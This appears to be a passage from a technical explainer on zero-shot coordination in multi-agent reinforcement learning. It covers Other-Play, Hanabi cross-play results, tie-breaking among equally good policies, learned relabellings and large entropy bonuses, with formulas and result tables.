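By the second fact, we can replace $\phi_1 \circ \phi$ with an independent random symmetry $\phi_2$:

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\big[J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2))\big] = J(\pi_\Phi).$$

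Here $\pi_\Phi$ is the joint policy in which each player mixes independently over all relabellings. In the lever game, a team that always pulls the third lever has an Other-Play score of 1/9, the same as two people who each pick one of the nine ordinary levers at random.

### Why two designers might both choose it

Hu and colleagues claim that Other-Play is the best learning rule for two designers who both adopt it. A learning rule takes a game and returns a policy. If the designers share no names for states, observations and actions, a training run is as likely to produce any relabelled version $\phi(\pi)$ as $\pi$ itself. Two agents from separate runs then behave like the independent mixture $\pi_\Phi$ and score $J_{OP}(\pi)$ on average. Other-Play picks the policy that maximises this score.

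A designer can't gain by switching to another rule while the other designer keeps Other-Play. Suppose a different policy for player 2 did better with an Other-Play partner. Then pairing that policy with player 1's old one would give a higher Other-Play score than the maximum, which is a contradiction.

The argument needs the full list of symmetries, which Hu and colleagues supplied by hand. Training must also find the highest Other-Play score, and it can fail to do so even in the lever game. The odd lever is the better choice only if the partner already pulls it more than about 11% of the time. Below that, learning in small steps can lead away from it, towards a random choice among the other nine. The proof also assumes that the best policy is unique apart from relabelling, but Treutlein and colleagues showed that it isn't always. The result also doesn't cover partners trained in other ways,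 such as self-play agents.

In Hanabi experiments, all the agents number the five colours the same way, but this would help only if the learning rule used the numbering.

### Training with separate relabellings

In Other-Play, the training software draws a random symmetry for each agent at the start of each game and keeps it fixed until the game ends. The software uses this symmetry to relabel the agent's observations, and translates the agent's chosen actions back before carrying them out. Everything else works as in ordinary self-play.

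Suppose Alice's version of a Hanabi game shows blue cards as red, while Bob's shows them as green. If Alice chooses the hint "red", the game carries out a blue hint, and Bob receives "green". He still learns which of his cards have that colour, and he sees the matching stack as green too, so he loses none of the grounded information. But a code in which "red" means "play your second card" fails, because Bob receives Alice's "red" as "red" in only one game in five on average.

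The agents need separate relabellings. If both had the same one, Alice's red would always reach Bob as red, and the private code would work as well as before. In a two-player game, relabelling one player is enough, because it provably gives the same average score as relabelling both independently.

Hu and colleagues describe the procedure as a special case of domain randomisation, in which designers vary a feature of the training conditions, such as the camera angle in photographs, so that the learner does not depend on it. Other-Play varies how the partner breaks the game's symmetries.

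Hayler and colleagues borrowed the idea to test language models. In their game of five equally good levers, each player sees the levers in a separate random order that stays fixed for ten rounds, so the players cannot coordinate by both choosing "lever 1".

### Results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues compared four methods in two-player Hanabi: SAD alone, SAD with Other-Play, SAD with an auxiliary task of predicting the status of one's own cards, and SAD with both. They trained each method on four network architectures, with one or two fully connected layers before the memory layers and with or without a connection that bypassed the memory. They used three random seeds for each architecture, which produced 12 agents per method. Each pair played 10,000 games.

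| Method | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.02 | 23.97 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 15.32 | 18.28 | 23.93 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 17.65 | 21.09 | 24.09 |
| SAD with both | 22.07 | 22.49 | 24.06 |

Other-Play raised the cross-play score by 12.8 points and lowered the self-play score by almost nothing. The auxiliary task alone, which has nothing to do with symmetry, raised the cross-play score slightly more. Agents trained with both scored only about 2 points lower in cross-play than in self-play, and Hu and colleagues later chose one of these agents to play with people.

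Several of these averages depend heavily on a single agent. Removing the worst agent raises the average by about 3 points for Other-Play alone and 3.4 for the auxiliary task alone, but by only 0.4 when the two are combined. So besides raising the average, combining them made failed runs less damaging.

The comparison between Other-Play and the auxiliary task is less certain than the reported standard errors of 0.65 and 0.69 points suggest. Each agent appears in 22 of the 132 off-diagonal cells, so the cells are not independent measurements. Forkel and colleagues have since proposed a different way to estimate the error in cross-play scores. Other-Play's improvement over plain SAD is so large that the added uncertainty hardly affects that comparison.

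Most of the points that Other-Play agents still lost came from games that ended early. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) tested the same agents in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* and counted how often pairs used up all three lives, scoring those games as zero. SAD pairs did so in 87.2% of games and Other-Play pairs in 30.8%. The games that Other-Play pairs survived must therefore have averaged about 22 points, not far below their self-play score.

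Cross-play scores also varied with the size of the network. Among agents trained with Other-Play alone, the simplest networks, with one fully connected layer and no bypass, cooperated almost perfectly with one another. With more complex networks, Hu and colleagues saw different strategies emerge and cross-play scores fall. A larger network can represent more ways of playing that score equally well, and Other-Play rules out only those that depend on particular colours. Separate runs of a small network are more likely to find the same simple strategy. There were only three agents of each architecture, though, which is too few to measure the effect of size reliably.

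### Reading the codes

To find out what their agents' hints meant, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 self-play games to measure how often each action followed each of the partner's actions. They arranged these frequencies in a matrix where each row is a hint, such as "colour 5", and each column is a response, such as "discard the first card" or "play the second card". They did this for the agent with the best cross-play score under each method and for that agent's worst partner.

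If an agent treats all colours alike, the five colour rows in its matrix look the same. The SAD agents' rows differed sharply, and the two agents' matrices also differed sharply from each other. These matrices showed the misunderstanding over the fifth colour described earlier.

With Other-Play, conventions of this kind disappeared. The best agent used colour hints mostly to tell its partner to keep a card or, together with a later rank hint, to narrow down which card it was. Hu and colleagues note that experienced human players don't usually play this way, but found the strategy easy to understand.

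The matrices can also reveal problems that are not visible in a cross-play score. Hu and colleagues trained two separate populations of four agents, in which each agent practised with the others in its population. Agents from different populations averaged about 20 points together, compared with 23.5 within a population. But the matrices showed that the populations used colour hints very differently and that both gave particular colours special meanings. Agents from different populations scored well together only because they seldom gave colour hints.

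A matrix of this kind describes a code only roughly, because it averages over all the situations in which a player gave a hint and shows only the next move. Two agents could have similar matrices and still disagree about what a hint means late in the game or after another hint.

### Conventions that break no symmetry

The best Other-Play agent's worst partner treated every colour hint as an instruction to play the fifth card. This private rule is as arbitrary as "red means play your second card", but Other-Play does not prevent it.

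Permuting the colours may turn a red hint into a blue one, but the response is still to play the fifth card, since card positions don't change. Every such permutation therefore leaves the policy unchanged, $\phi(\pi) = \pi$, so the policy's Other-Play score equals its self-play score. Another team could just as well use any colour hint to mean "play your first card". No permutation of the colours turns one rule into the other, so neither team meets the other's rule in training.

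Rank hints leave even more room for private codes. One team could use "1" to mean "play your first card", "2" to mean "play your second card", and so on, while another could match ranks to positions in a different order. Permuting the colours changes neither code, but players with different codes would misread each other's hints. Colour permutations would also leave unchanged the rank hints that Rainbow agents used to mark the newest card as playable.

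*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) states that the symmetries of the environment limit how well Other-Play can do. In a game without symmetries, the only relabelling is the one that changes nothing, so Other-Play is the same as self-play.

The auxiliary task pushes agents towards grounded information, so it probably reduces some of the arbitrariness that Other-Play leaves. This would explain why the two worked better together than either did alone.

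### Networks that treat colours alike by construction

Other-Play doesn't guarantee an equivariant policy even for the symmetries on its list. The network has to learn from many relabelled games that colours are interchangeable, and it may learn this only approximately. Muglich and colleagues instead build the symmetry into the network. Given a network $\psi$ and a group $G$ of relabellings, they construct

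$$S(\psi)(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} g^{-1}\,\psi(g\,x).$$

For each relabelling $g$, this new network relabels the input $x$, runs the original network on it and translates the output back to the original labels, then averages the results over all $g$. If someone relabels the input beforehand, the average still covers the same relabellings in a different order, so the output changes only in its labels. This works only if combining any two relabellings in $G$ gives another one in $G$. The designers can apply the construction during training or to a finished agent.

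Using all 120 colour permutations would have taken a lot of computation, so Muglich and colleagues used groups of five and ten. They also averaged the network's memory over the relabellings at each step. Agents trained with Other-Play on one of these groups, with the construction applied afterwards, averaged 15.45 points in cross-play with five relabellings and 16.08 with ten. The Other-Play agents trained with all 120 averaged 15.32. The difference between 16.08 and 15.32 is only about one standard error, but pairs of the new agents lost all their lives less often, in 19.7% of games with ten relabellings.

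Applying the construction to finished agents gives a cleaner comparison, because the same agents play before and after:

| Agents | Cross-play before | Cross-play after, with ten relabellings |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 15.32 | 16.48 |

All three improvements are statistically significant at the 1% level. The construction does not change a network that is already equivariant, so the gain in the last row means the Other-Play agents had not fully learned the symmetry. SAD agents gained little. Muglich and colleagues point out that if an agent acts very differently under each relabelling, averaging its choices brings it closer to acting at random, which doesn't help a partner.

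Results with another learning algorithm suggest that even perfect colour symmetry can leave most cross-play failures in place. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) trained Hanabi agents with independent proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts each agent's policy directly instead of choosing actions by their Q-values. Five agents trained this way averaged 4.02 points in cross-play. Five trained with Other-Play on all 120 colour permutations scored 23.81 in self-play but averaged only 8.61 in cross-play, far below the 15.32 that SAD agents reached with Other-Play. Making the Other-Play agents' policies exactly equivariant after training raised their median cross-play score only from 8.14 to 8.70. Most of their remaining misunderstandings therefore probably came from conventions that treat all colours alike.

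## When several Other-Play solutions are equally good

Two agents can both maximise the Other-Play objective and still fail when they play together, because there can be several optimal policies that aren't relabellings of one another. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a very small game.

Suppose two players face two identical levers for two rounds. In each round, they each pull one lever at the same time, and the team earns a point if they pull the same one. Each player then sees what the other pulled. The players have no distinct roles, so they can't agree to follow "the first player".

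In the first round neither lever stands out, so each player picks at random and they match half the time. If they don't match, exactly one of them needs to switch levers, but nothing determines which one. If each player keeps the same lever with probability $p$, they match in the next round with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half.

If they match, one lever is now "the one we both pulled" and the other is "the one neither of us pulled". Both players can tell these apart, so they can make sure of a second point either by both repeating or by both switching. The expected score is the same:

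$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1.25.$$

The first term comes from the first round, the second from the second round after a match, and the third from the second round after a miss. When a repeater plays with a switcher, they always miss after a match, so the second term is zero and they average 0.75. Two players who pulled levers at random in both rounds would average 1.

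Other-Play can't separate the two policies because both respect the game's symmetry. Swapping the levers' names changes neither "pull the same lever again" nor "pull the other one". Each relabelling also lasts for the whole game, so a player who repeats a lever never appears to switch.

In Treutlein and colleagues' own version, players lose a point for a mismatch. Repeaters and switchers each average 0.5 with their own kind and −0.5 with the other. The game is the same except that each round's score is doubled and then reduced by 1.

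### Precedent in repeated games

Economists had studied this problem three decades earlier. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) analysed repeated coordination games in which players use precedents as focal points, so matching once helps them to keep matching. The players must treat indistinguishable actions alike, and players in the same position must use the same strategy. These restrictions are much the same as symmetry-equivariance.

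Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, objected that a precedent doesn't determine what players should do next. With two actions, players who have matched can repeat the same action or alternate between the two, and both plans are optimal. A player has a reason to repeat only if the partner will repeat too, and the partner faces the same question. Goyal and Janssen concluded that the players need a further convention for choosing among the optimal plans.

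With three identical levers instead of two, there is only one optimal strategy, as Goyal and Janssen point out. Players who match should repeat their choice, because they can't tell the other two levers apart. Players who miss should both move to the only lever that neither has pulled. Over two rounds this strategy earns $\tfrac{1}{3} + 1 \approx 1.33$ points on average, more than the 1.25 available with two levers, even though a match in the first round is less likely.

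Adding a fourth lever creates a new tie between two rules. After pulling different levers, the players can choose at random either between the two levers they pulled or between the two they didn't. They have a 50% chance of matching if they follow the same rule, and no chance if they follow different ones.

With ten levers and two rounds, Treutlein and colleagues again find a single solution, in which players repeat their choice after a match and choose between the two levers already pulled after a miss. A third round would again allow more than one solution, since players who missed and then matched could either stay on the same lever or both move to the other of those two levers. When the game goes on forever, Goyal and Janssen report ties between solutions when there are two, four, or at least six actions.

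People don't always find the best strategy, even when there is only one. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* reports evidence of optimal play when the task demanded little thought and players had limited information. Irrelevant information and more complex tasks could both hinder optimal play.

### The label-free coordination problem

Hu and colleagues assumed that the designers share no labels, but they didn't define this formally. Treutlein and colleagues defined it using isomorphisms, which match the players, states, actions and observations of two games one to one. The two games must have the same number of rounds, and an isomorphism must meet the same conditions on probabilities and rewards as a symmetry. A symmetry is an isomorphism from a game to itself.

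For example, we can swap the numbers on the second player's levers but not the first player's, so that the players now score when they pull levers with different numbers. The reward table looks different, but the game is the same, and any policy for one version translates into a policy for the other with the same expected score.

The label-free coordination game has one designer for each player and proceeds as follows:

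1. Each designer receives an independently and randomly relabelled version of the same game.
2. The designer runs a learning algorithm on that version, which produces policies for the whole team.
3. A random isomorphism translates these policies back into the original game.
4. Each designer keeps the policy for their own player and discards the rest.
5. The resulting agents play one game together, and all the designers receive its score.

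For two designers with algorithms $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the expected score is

$$U(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi_1^{(1)}, \pi_2^{(2)})\big],$$

where $\pi_i^{(i)}$ is the policy that designer $i$ contributes. The label-free coordination problem is to find one algorithm $\sigma$ to recommend to everyone, so that $U(\sigma, \sigma)$ is as large as possible.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that an algorithm that sometimes learns to repeat and sometimes to switch does not solve this problem for the two-lever game. Every run reaches the highest Other-Play score. But if two runs learn different policies with probability $\beta$, the expected score when their agents play together is $1.25 - \beta/2$, with one point per match. If half the runs learn each policy, $\beta$ is one half and the agents average 1 point, no better than pulling levers at random.

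### What remains of the optimality claim

Hu and colleagues claimed that Other-Play is a best reply to itself and the best possible equilibrium for two designers. Their proof does not account for learning rules that also mix policies that are not relabelled versions of each other, such as repeating and switching.

Both claims can then fail. Suppose both designers use an Other-Play algorithm that learns to repeat in 70% of runs and to switch in 30%. Two agents from separate runs agree 58% of the time and average 1.04 points. If one designer changed to an algorithm that always learns to repeat and the other kept the original, the average would rise to 1.10, so the original pair is not in equilibrium. With an even split, neither designer could gain by changing alone, but this equilibrium averages 1 point and another averages 1.25.

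Treutlein and colleagues prove that if all the designers use the same algorithm, their agents can't average more than the highest Other-Play score. This is because random relabelling makes the agents' combined behaviour symmetric, and a symmetric policy earns the same under both objectives. Other-Play reaches this limit if all its solutions are compatible with each other, so Hu and colleagues' argument holds in games like the original one-round lever game.

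Ties may also explain some of the failures in Hanabi. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the gap between Other-Play's self-play and cross-play scores may come from the objective rather than poor optimisation. The private rank-hint codes described in the previous section fit this explanation. But Treutlein and colleagues didn't run experiments in Hanabi, so we don't know how many of the lost points come from ties.

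### Other-Play with tie-breaking

Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is for all the designers to rank the tied policies in the same way and keep the top one. The ranking must give relabelled versions of the same policy equal values, and only one kind of policy can have the top value. A designer could, for example, prefer the policy whose actions are more strongly correlated across rounds, which here means repeating.

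They wanted a ranking that could be applied to many games without someone thinking of a new criterion each time, so they used a neural network with random weights. The procedure is:

1. Train $K$ joint policies with Other-Play, using different random seeds.
2. Record 2,048 games for each policy, with the players' labels permuted at random.
3. Replace the labels in each record with numbers that show only the order in which things first appeared. A pair that pulled lever 2 twice gets 0, 0, while a pair that moved from lever 2 to lever 1 gets 0, 1.
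4. Feed each record to the random network, which turns it into a single number. Average these numbers over all the games and over both orderings of the players.
5. Keep the policy with the highest average.

The designers must use the same random network, but each trains their own policies. Agreeing on a random seed for training instead wouldn't work, because relabelling changes the training data. The same seed could therefore lead one designer to a repeater and the other to a switcher.

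Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with a valid tie-breaking rule solves the label-free coordination problem, and that no designer gains by being the only one to abandon it. They also prove that a random ranking is valid with probability 1 if it depends on the description of the game as well. Their experiments used the simpler version above.

Treutlein and colleagues define symmetry in a way that lets the players swap places, so the best policy may have to be random. For example, suppose a one-round game pays 1 if the players choose different actions, −1/2 if both choose A and −1 if both choose B. A policy that assigns A to one player and B to the other averages only 1/8 under Other-Play, because two separately trained agents may both take the same role. If each player instead chooses A with probability 4/7, they average 1/7. An agent that always takes the action it rates highest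 can't randomize like this, so Treutlein and colleagues trained their agents with a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

They tested tie-breaking in two games, the two-lever game with a penalty for mismatches and an "asymmetric" game with a third lever and a third round. The third lever is useless in the first two rounds, but in the last round the first player earns the team a point by pulling it. This gives the players distinct roles, so after a first-round mismatch they can agree on which player should change levers, and either choice is equally good. After a first-round match, they can either repeat or switch, so there are four incompatible optimal policies in total.

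For each game, Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 joint policies and divided them into ten sets of 32, with each set standing for one designer. They repeated the tie-breaking with 20 different random networks. The average cross-play scores were:

| Policies to choose from ($K$) | Two-lever game (optimum 0.5) | Asymmetric game (optimum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain Other-Play) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
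| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |

In the two-lever game, 50.9% of the policies belonged to one kind and 49.1% to the other, so plain Other-Play scored about as well as random play. If a designer has two policies to choose from, the chance that neither is of the preferred kind is about one in four. With eight, it is about one in 256, which explains why the scores rise so quickly. In the asymmetric game, the four kinds made up 44%, 21%, 19% and 16% of the policies. The designers could have broken that tie by choosing the most common kind, but this would be unreliable with a nearly even split.

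These toy games have two and four kinds of solution. Hanabi may have far more, and a designer would need to train enough agents to find the preferred kind.

### Whether the formal problem is the right one

Treutlein and colleagues don't think their optimal algorithm satisfactorily solves zero-shot coordination. Designers who agree on a random network have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. They have only moved the convention from the choice of action to that of policy, much as Goyal and Janssen had argued about rational players. Treutlein and colleagues consider it reasonable to repeat a choice after a match, but only 4 of the 20 random networks favoured this policy. The other 16 would produce agents that cooperate perfectly with each other but fail with a partner who sticks to a successful choice.

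Tie-breaking could still be useful where a central authority can recommend a rule to everyone. Designers might also break ties the same way without agreeing on a rule if they share a natural bias, such as a preference for simple policies.

Sometimes none of the tied policies is sensible. In the asymmetric game, under every optimal policy, one designated player must change levers after a miss, and Treutlein and colleagues see no good reason to choose one player over the other. They would prefer both players to choose at random in that case, which would average 1.5 points instead of 2. But no algorithm that is optimal in the label-free problem can learn this policy, because the problem rewards designers for agreeing on the arbitrary choice.

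Treating more policies as equivalent would remove some ties, but it can also prevent players from using what they learn during the game. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general way to choose among equilibria that, like Other-Play, ignores labels. Treutlein and colleagues show that, in one natural translation of the ten-lever game into this framework, the levers can be relabelled separately in each round. The players then can't repeat a successful choice, so they pull levers at random throughout. With one point per match, they would average 0.2 points over two rounds, compared with 0.65 for the Other-Play solution. Treutlein and colleagues leave open whether an intermediate notion of symmetry would remove the ties and still let players use what they learn.

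They also propose a different setting for zero-shot coordination, in which designers may share high-level ideas about a learning algorithm but not code, parameters or random seeds. Each designer would write and train their own version. This setting rules out a shared random network, but it has no precise definition because no clear line separates a high-level idea from an implementation detail. A method with only one solution, such as off-belief learning, would not need a tie-breaking rule.

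## Avoiding broken symmetries without a list of them

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries before training starts. Hu and colleagues could write one for Hanabi by hand because the five colours are clearly interchangeable under the rules. In many games the symmetries are harder to spot. Two newer approaches don't need the list. One learns useful relabellings from trained agents, and the other adjusts ordinary self-play so that separate runs arrive at the same policy.

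### Why symmetries are hard to find

Finding a game's symmetries is closely related to the graph isomorphism problem. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one produces the other. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008) proved in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* that finding the symmetries of a single-agent decision problem is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic.

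Finding symmetries is no easier in games with several players. In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study one-round games written out as payoff tables. They turn any graph into a game in which two players each name a point, and the payoff depends only on whether the two points are the same, joined or not joined. A relabelling that preserves the payoffs must then send joined points to joined points, so a method for finding the game's symmetries would also find the graph's. This holds even if the players share all their payoffs. No known algorithm is guaranteed to find a graph's symmetries in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size.

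Programs for comparing graphs are fast on most examples, so the size of the game is often the bigger obstacle. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran used one of these programs on a simplified football game, in which an attacker and a defender move around a grid. They reached the program's size limit with an 11 by 10 grid, which has only 11,990 possible arrangements of the two players, far fewer than the number of possible states in Hanabi.

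The football game also shows why a handwritten list may be wrong. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran had assumed that the top half of the pitch mirrored the bottom half, but the program found that it didn't, because the game always restarted from the same off-centre position after a collision. When they corrected this, the program found further symmetries they had not thought of. For example, moving north against the northern wall has the same effect as standing still.

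A list of exact symmetries also leaves out near-symmetries. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which two players must choose the same colour. Three colours pay 11.9, 12 and 12.1, and red pays 10. No swap of colours preserves these payoffs exactly, so Other-Play would act like self-play and choose the colour worth 12.1. But if the players are slightly unsure of the payoffs, they may do better by choosing red.

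### Relabellings that preserve good scores

An exact symmetry preserves the score of every policy. Muglich and colleagues relax this requirement in *Expected Return Symmetries*, accepting any relabelling of actions and observations that turns the best self-play policies into others that are equally good, even if the relabelling changes the rules of the game.

Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. If both choose 0, they earn a point immediately, and if both choose 1, they earn it one step later. They earn nothing if they differ. Swapping 0 and 1 is not a symmetry of this game, because it changes when the point arrives. But a team that always chooses 0 scores the same as a team that always chooses 1, and players from different teams earn nothing when paired. The swap is therefore an expected return symmetry, and Other-Play can use it to train each agent with both kinds of partner.

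The formal definition uses policies that explore according to how good each action is:

$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^i_\pi(h,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^i_\pi(h,a')/\alpha\big)}.$$

Here $Q^i_\pi(h,a)$ is the total reward player $i$ can expect after history $h$ if it takes action $a$ and everyone then follows $\pi$. The number $\alpha$ controls the randomness: a small $\alpha$ makes the best action almost certain, and a large one makes all actions almost equally likely. If $\Pi^\alpha_*$ is the set of such policies with the highest self-play score, the expected return symmetries are

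$$\Phi^{ER} = \{\phi : \phi(\pi) \in \Pi^\alpha_* \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi^\alpha_*\}.$$

Every exact symmetry belongs to this set. The exploration matters because a policy that always took its best action would never reach most situations, so a relabelling could change what it does in those situations without lowering its score.

The choice of relabellings involves a trade-off between varying the training partner and keeping it competent. If the only relabelling is the one that changes nothing, Other-Play is ordinary self-play. With every conceivable relabelling, most training partners would play badly, and the agent would learn to cooperate with someone who acts at random. Expected return symmetries vary the partner more than exact symmetries do, while keeping it competent.

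More variety is useful only if the game offers a safer way to play. In the game with 0 and 1, every policy averages half a point once the swap is on the list of symmetries. Two designers could have done better by agreeing to prefer the earlier payment, but the swap removes that difference in timing.

### Learning the relabellings

In Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues had each agent find its own relabellings:

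1. The agent trains six self-play policies from different random seeds and then freezes them.
2. It picks two of the game's 20 actions and swaps them in all six policies.
3. It trains a neural network to translate what the policies observe, so that they score as highly as possible with the two actions swapped.
4. It repeats this for 64 pairs of actions, chosen at random from the 190 possible pairs, and keeps the 11 relabellings that best preserve the score.
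5. It searches another 64 pairs, this time also favouring translations that combine well with the first 11 and cancel out when applied twice. It uses the best 11 from this search for Other-Play.

For example, if the swapped actions are the red and blue hints, the network can restore the original score by swapping red and blue everywhere in the observations. This recovers an exact symmetry. Swapping the hints "1" and "2" is not an exact symmetry, but if a team uses these hints mainly as a code for card positions, a translation might still preserve most of its score.

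Only 10 of the 190 pairs consist of two colour hints, so a random sample of 64 contains three or four of them on average. Most of the 11 relabellings an agent keeps must therefore involve something other than colours, so they could break some of the private codes that colour permutations leave intact.

The learned relabellings are only approximate. Muglich and colleagues tested a set of 11 on six policies not used in the search. Applying one relabelling reduced the average self-play score from about 24.0 to 23.3, and applying three in a row reduced it to 20.9. The search also requires a lot of computation. At 2.25 billion time steps per pair, the second round alone takes 144 billion steps for each agent.

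### Eleven learned relabellings against 120 exact ones

The two-player Hanabi experiment by Muglich and colleagues, described earlier, compared plain self-play with Other-Play using all 120 colour permutations. It also included a third group of five agents that used Other-Play with learned relabellings. All three groups used independent proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and each agent was the highest-scoring of five trained policies.

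They also tested the effect of averaging each finished policy over a set of relabellings, as in the equivariant networks described earlier. The last two columns show the median cross-play score after this step:

| Training | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play | Median, averaged over colour permutations | Median, averaged over learned relabellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
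| Other-Play, 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 | 8.70 | 9.91 |
| Other-Play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 | 22.50 | 22.25 |

The learned relabellings raised the mean cross-play score by 13 points over the exact ones and barely lowered self-play scores. No two agents shared a list, so this is a fair test of zero-shot coordination. Almost all the improvement came from training. Averaging a finished policy added at most 1.8 points and did not usefully improve the self-play agents, although Muglich and colleagues write that it improved all three groups.

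The best agent trained with learned relabellings still had a convention of often using a rank hint to tell its partner to play the fifth card. The colour-permutation agent did this too, but less consistently. The learned relabellings therefore seem to have led separate runs towards similar conventions instead of eliminating them.

The method did much less well in one kitchen of Overcooked V2, where Muglich and colleagues searched for relabellings that made pairs of separately trained policies compatible. The cross-play score rose from 6.7 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28, so the gap narrowed mainly because the agents became much worse at the game.

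Learned relabellings also share a limit of Other-Play. In the repeated game with two identical levers, some agents can still learn to repeat their choice after a match while others learn to switch levers. With three levers, where the best solution is unique, all five agents recovered exactly the six permutations of the levers. Muglich and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on which policies the agent uses for its search.

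### The entropy bonus

The other approach needs no relabellings. Many policy-gradient methods already include a small reward for acting unpredictably, which keeps the agent exploring. They measure unpredictability by entropy:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid h)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\log \pi(a \mid h).$$

Entropy is zero if the agent is certain to take one action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Forkel and colleagues found that making the entropy bonus much larger than usual can stop separate training runs from settling on different conventions.

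If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, training moves $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first term raises the self-play score, and the second makes the agent's choice in each situation more random. The entropy coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

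This bonus does not encourage agents to seek situations where they can act more randomly later. A related method, maximum entropy reinforcement learning, does, which can strengthen the incentive to form arbitrary conventions. Suppose two actions are equivalent, and a team that coordinates on either one reaches an extra round with ten meaningless choices. That round offers additional entropy, so a larger maximum entropy bonus gives the team more reason to settle on one of the two actions.

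### Why every run reaches the same policy

Forkel and colleagues prove that every finite game of this kind has a threshold for $\alpha$. Above it, training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and this policy is symmetry-equivariant. The proof has four main steps:

1. If the bonus is overwhelmingly large, rewards hardly matter. The only policy that training leaves unchanged is the one that chooses all actions with equal probability.
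2. Lowering $\alpha$ from there has the same effect as gradually introducing the rewards. While their influence is small, the resting point moves slightly but stays unique in its neighbourhood, and training still pulls nearby policies towards it.
3. Rewards are bounded, so they cannot sustain a very strong preference for any action against a large bonus. Every training path therefore ends up in this neighbourhood, whatever its starting point.
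4. Relabelling a resting policy by a symmetry gives another resting policy, because the game and the bonus look the same after relabelling. Since there is only one, the relabelled policy must be the original.

The last step uses the symmetries without anyone having to identify them. The theorem also covers conventions that break no symmetry, because it allows only one outcome.

The theorem assumes that the policy stores separate numbers for every history and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered ordinary training, with finite steps and noisy estimates, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof. They still conjecture that the result holds for ordinary training. The theorem does not cover neural networks, so experiments are needed to test whether the result carries over to games like Hanabi.

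### The bonus at work in a small game

The three-action game from the discussion of Other-Play shows where the threshold comes from. Matching on A or B scores 2 points, mixing the two loses 2, and C always scores 1. Self-play settles on A or B, so agents trained separately average 0 points together when they could have scored 1 with C.

Suppose both players choose A with probability $p$, B with probability $q$ and C with probability $r$. Then A is worth $2p - 2q + r$ to either player, and B is worth $-2p + 2q + r$. When training comes to rest, each action's probability is proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, the same form that expected return symmetries use. Comparing A with B gives

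$$\log\frac{p}{q} = \frac{4(p-q)}{\alpha}.$$

Equal probabilities always satisfy this equation. But a small preference for A makes A more valuable to the partner, which strengthens the partner's preference for A. The bonus pushes the probabilities back toward equality. If $p$ and $q$ are both close to some value $x$, the left side is about $(p-q)/x$, so the preference grows if $\alpha$ is below $4x$ and dies out if it is above. At the balance point, $x$ is about 0.27, so the threshold for $\alpha$ is about 1.1.

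Forkel and colleagues trained five runs at each of six coefficients from 0.4 to 1.4 and found that the change occurs between 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.2, the players choose A and B with probability 0.28 each and C with probability 0.44. This policy treats A and B alike, but it averages only 0.69 points because the players still choose at random.

The remedy is to take the most probable action after training. In this game, both players then always choose C and earn 1. This step, which Forkel and colleagues call greedification, also preserves the symmetry. Because the probabilities follow $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, the most probable action has the highest estimated value. But that estimate is for a partner who still acts as randomly as during training.

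### Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai

In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues used independent PPO with a network that has memory. They compared a coefficient of 0.01 with one of 0.05, or 0.08 for five players, and took the most probable action after training. Each average comes from four runs, or from five runs in the five-player game:

| Players | Self-play, low bonus | Cross-play, low bonus | Self-play, high bonus | Cross-play, high bonus |
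|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the higher bonus almost eliminated the gap between self-play and cross-play, and lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points. The cross-play score beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a variant of off-belief learning. Forkel and colleagues chose the coefficient in one set of runs and measured these scores in new ones, to avoid reporting a lucky result.

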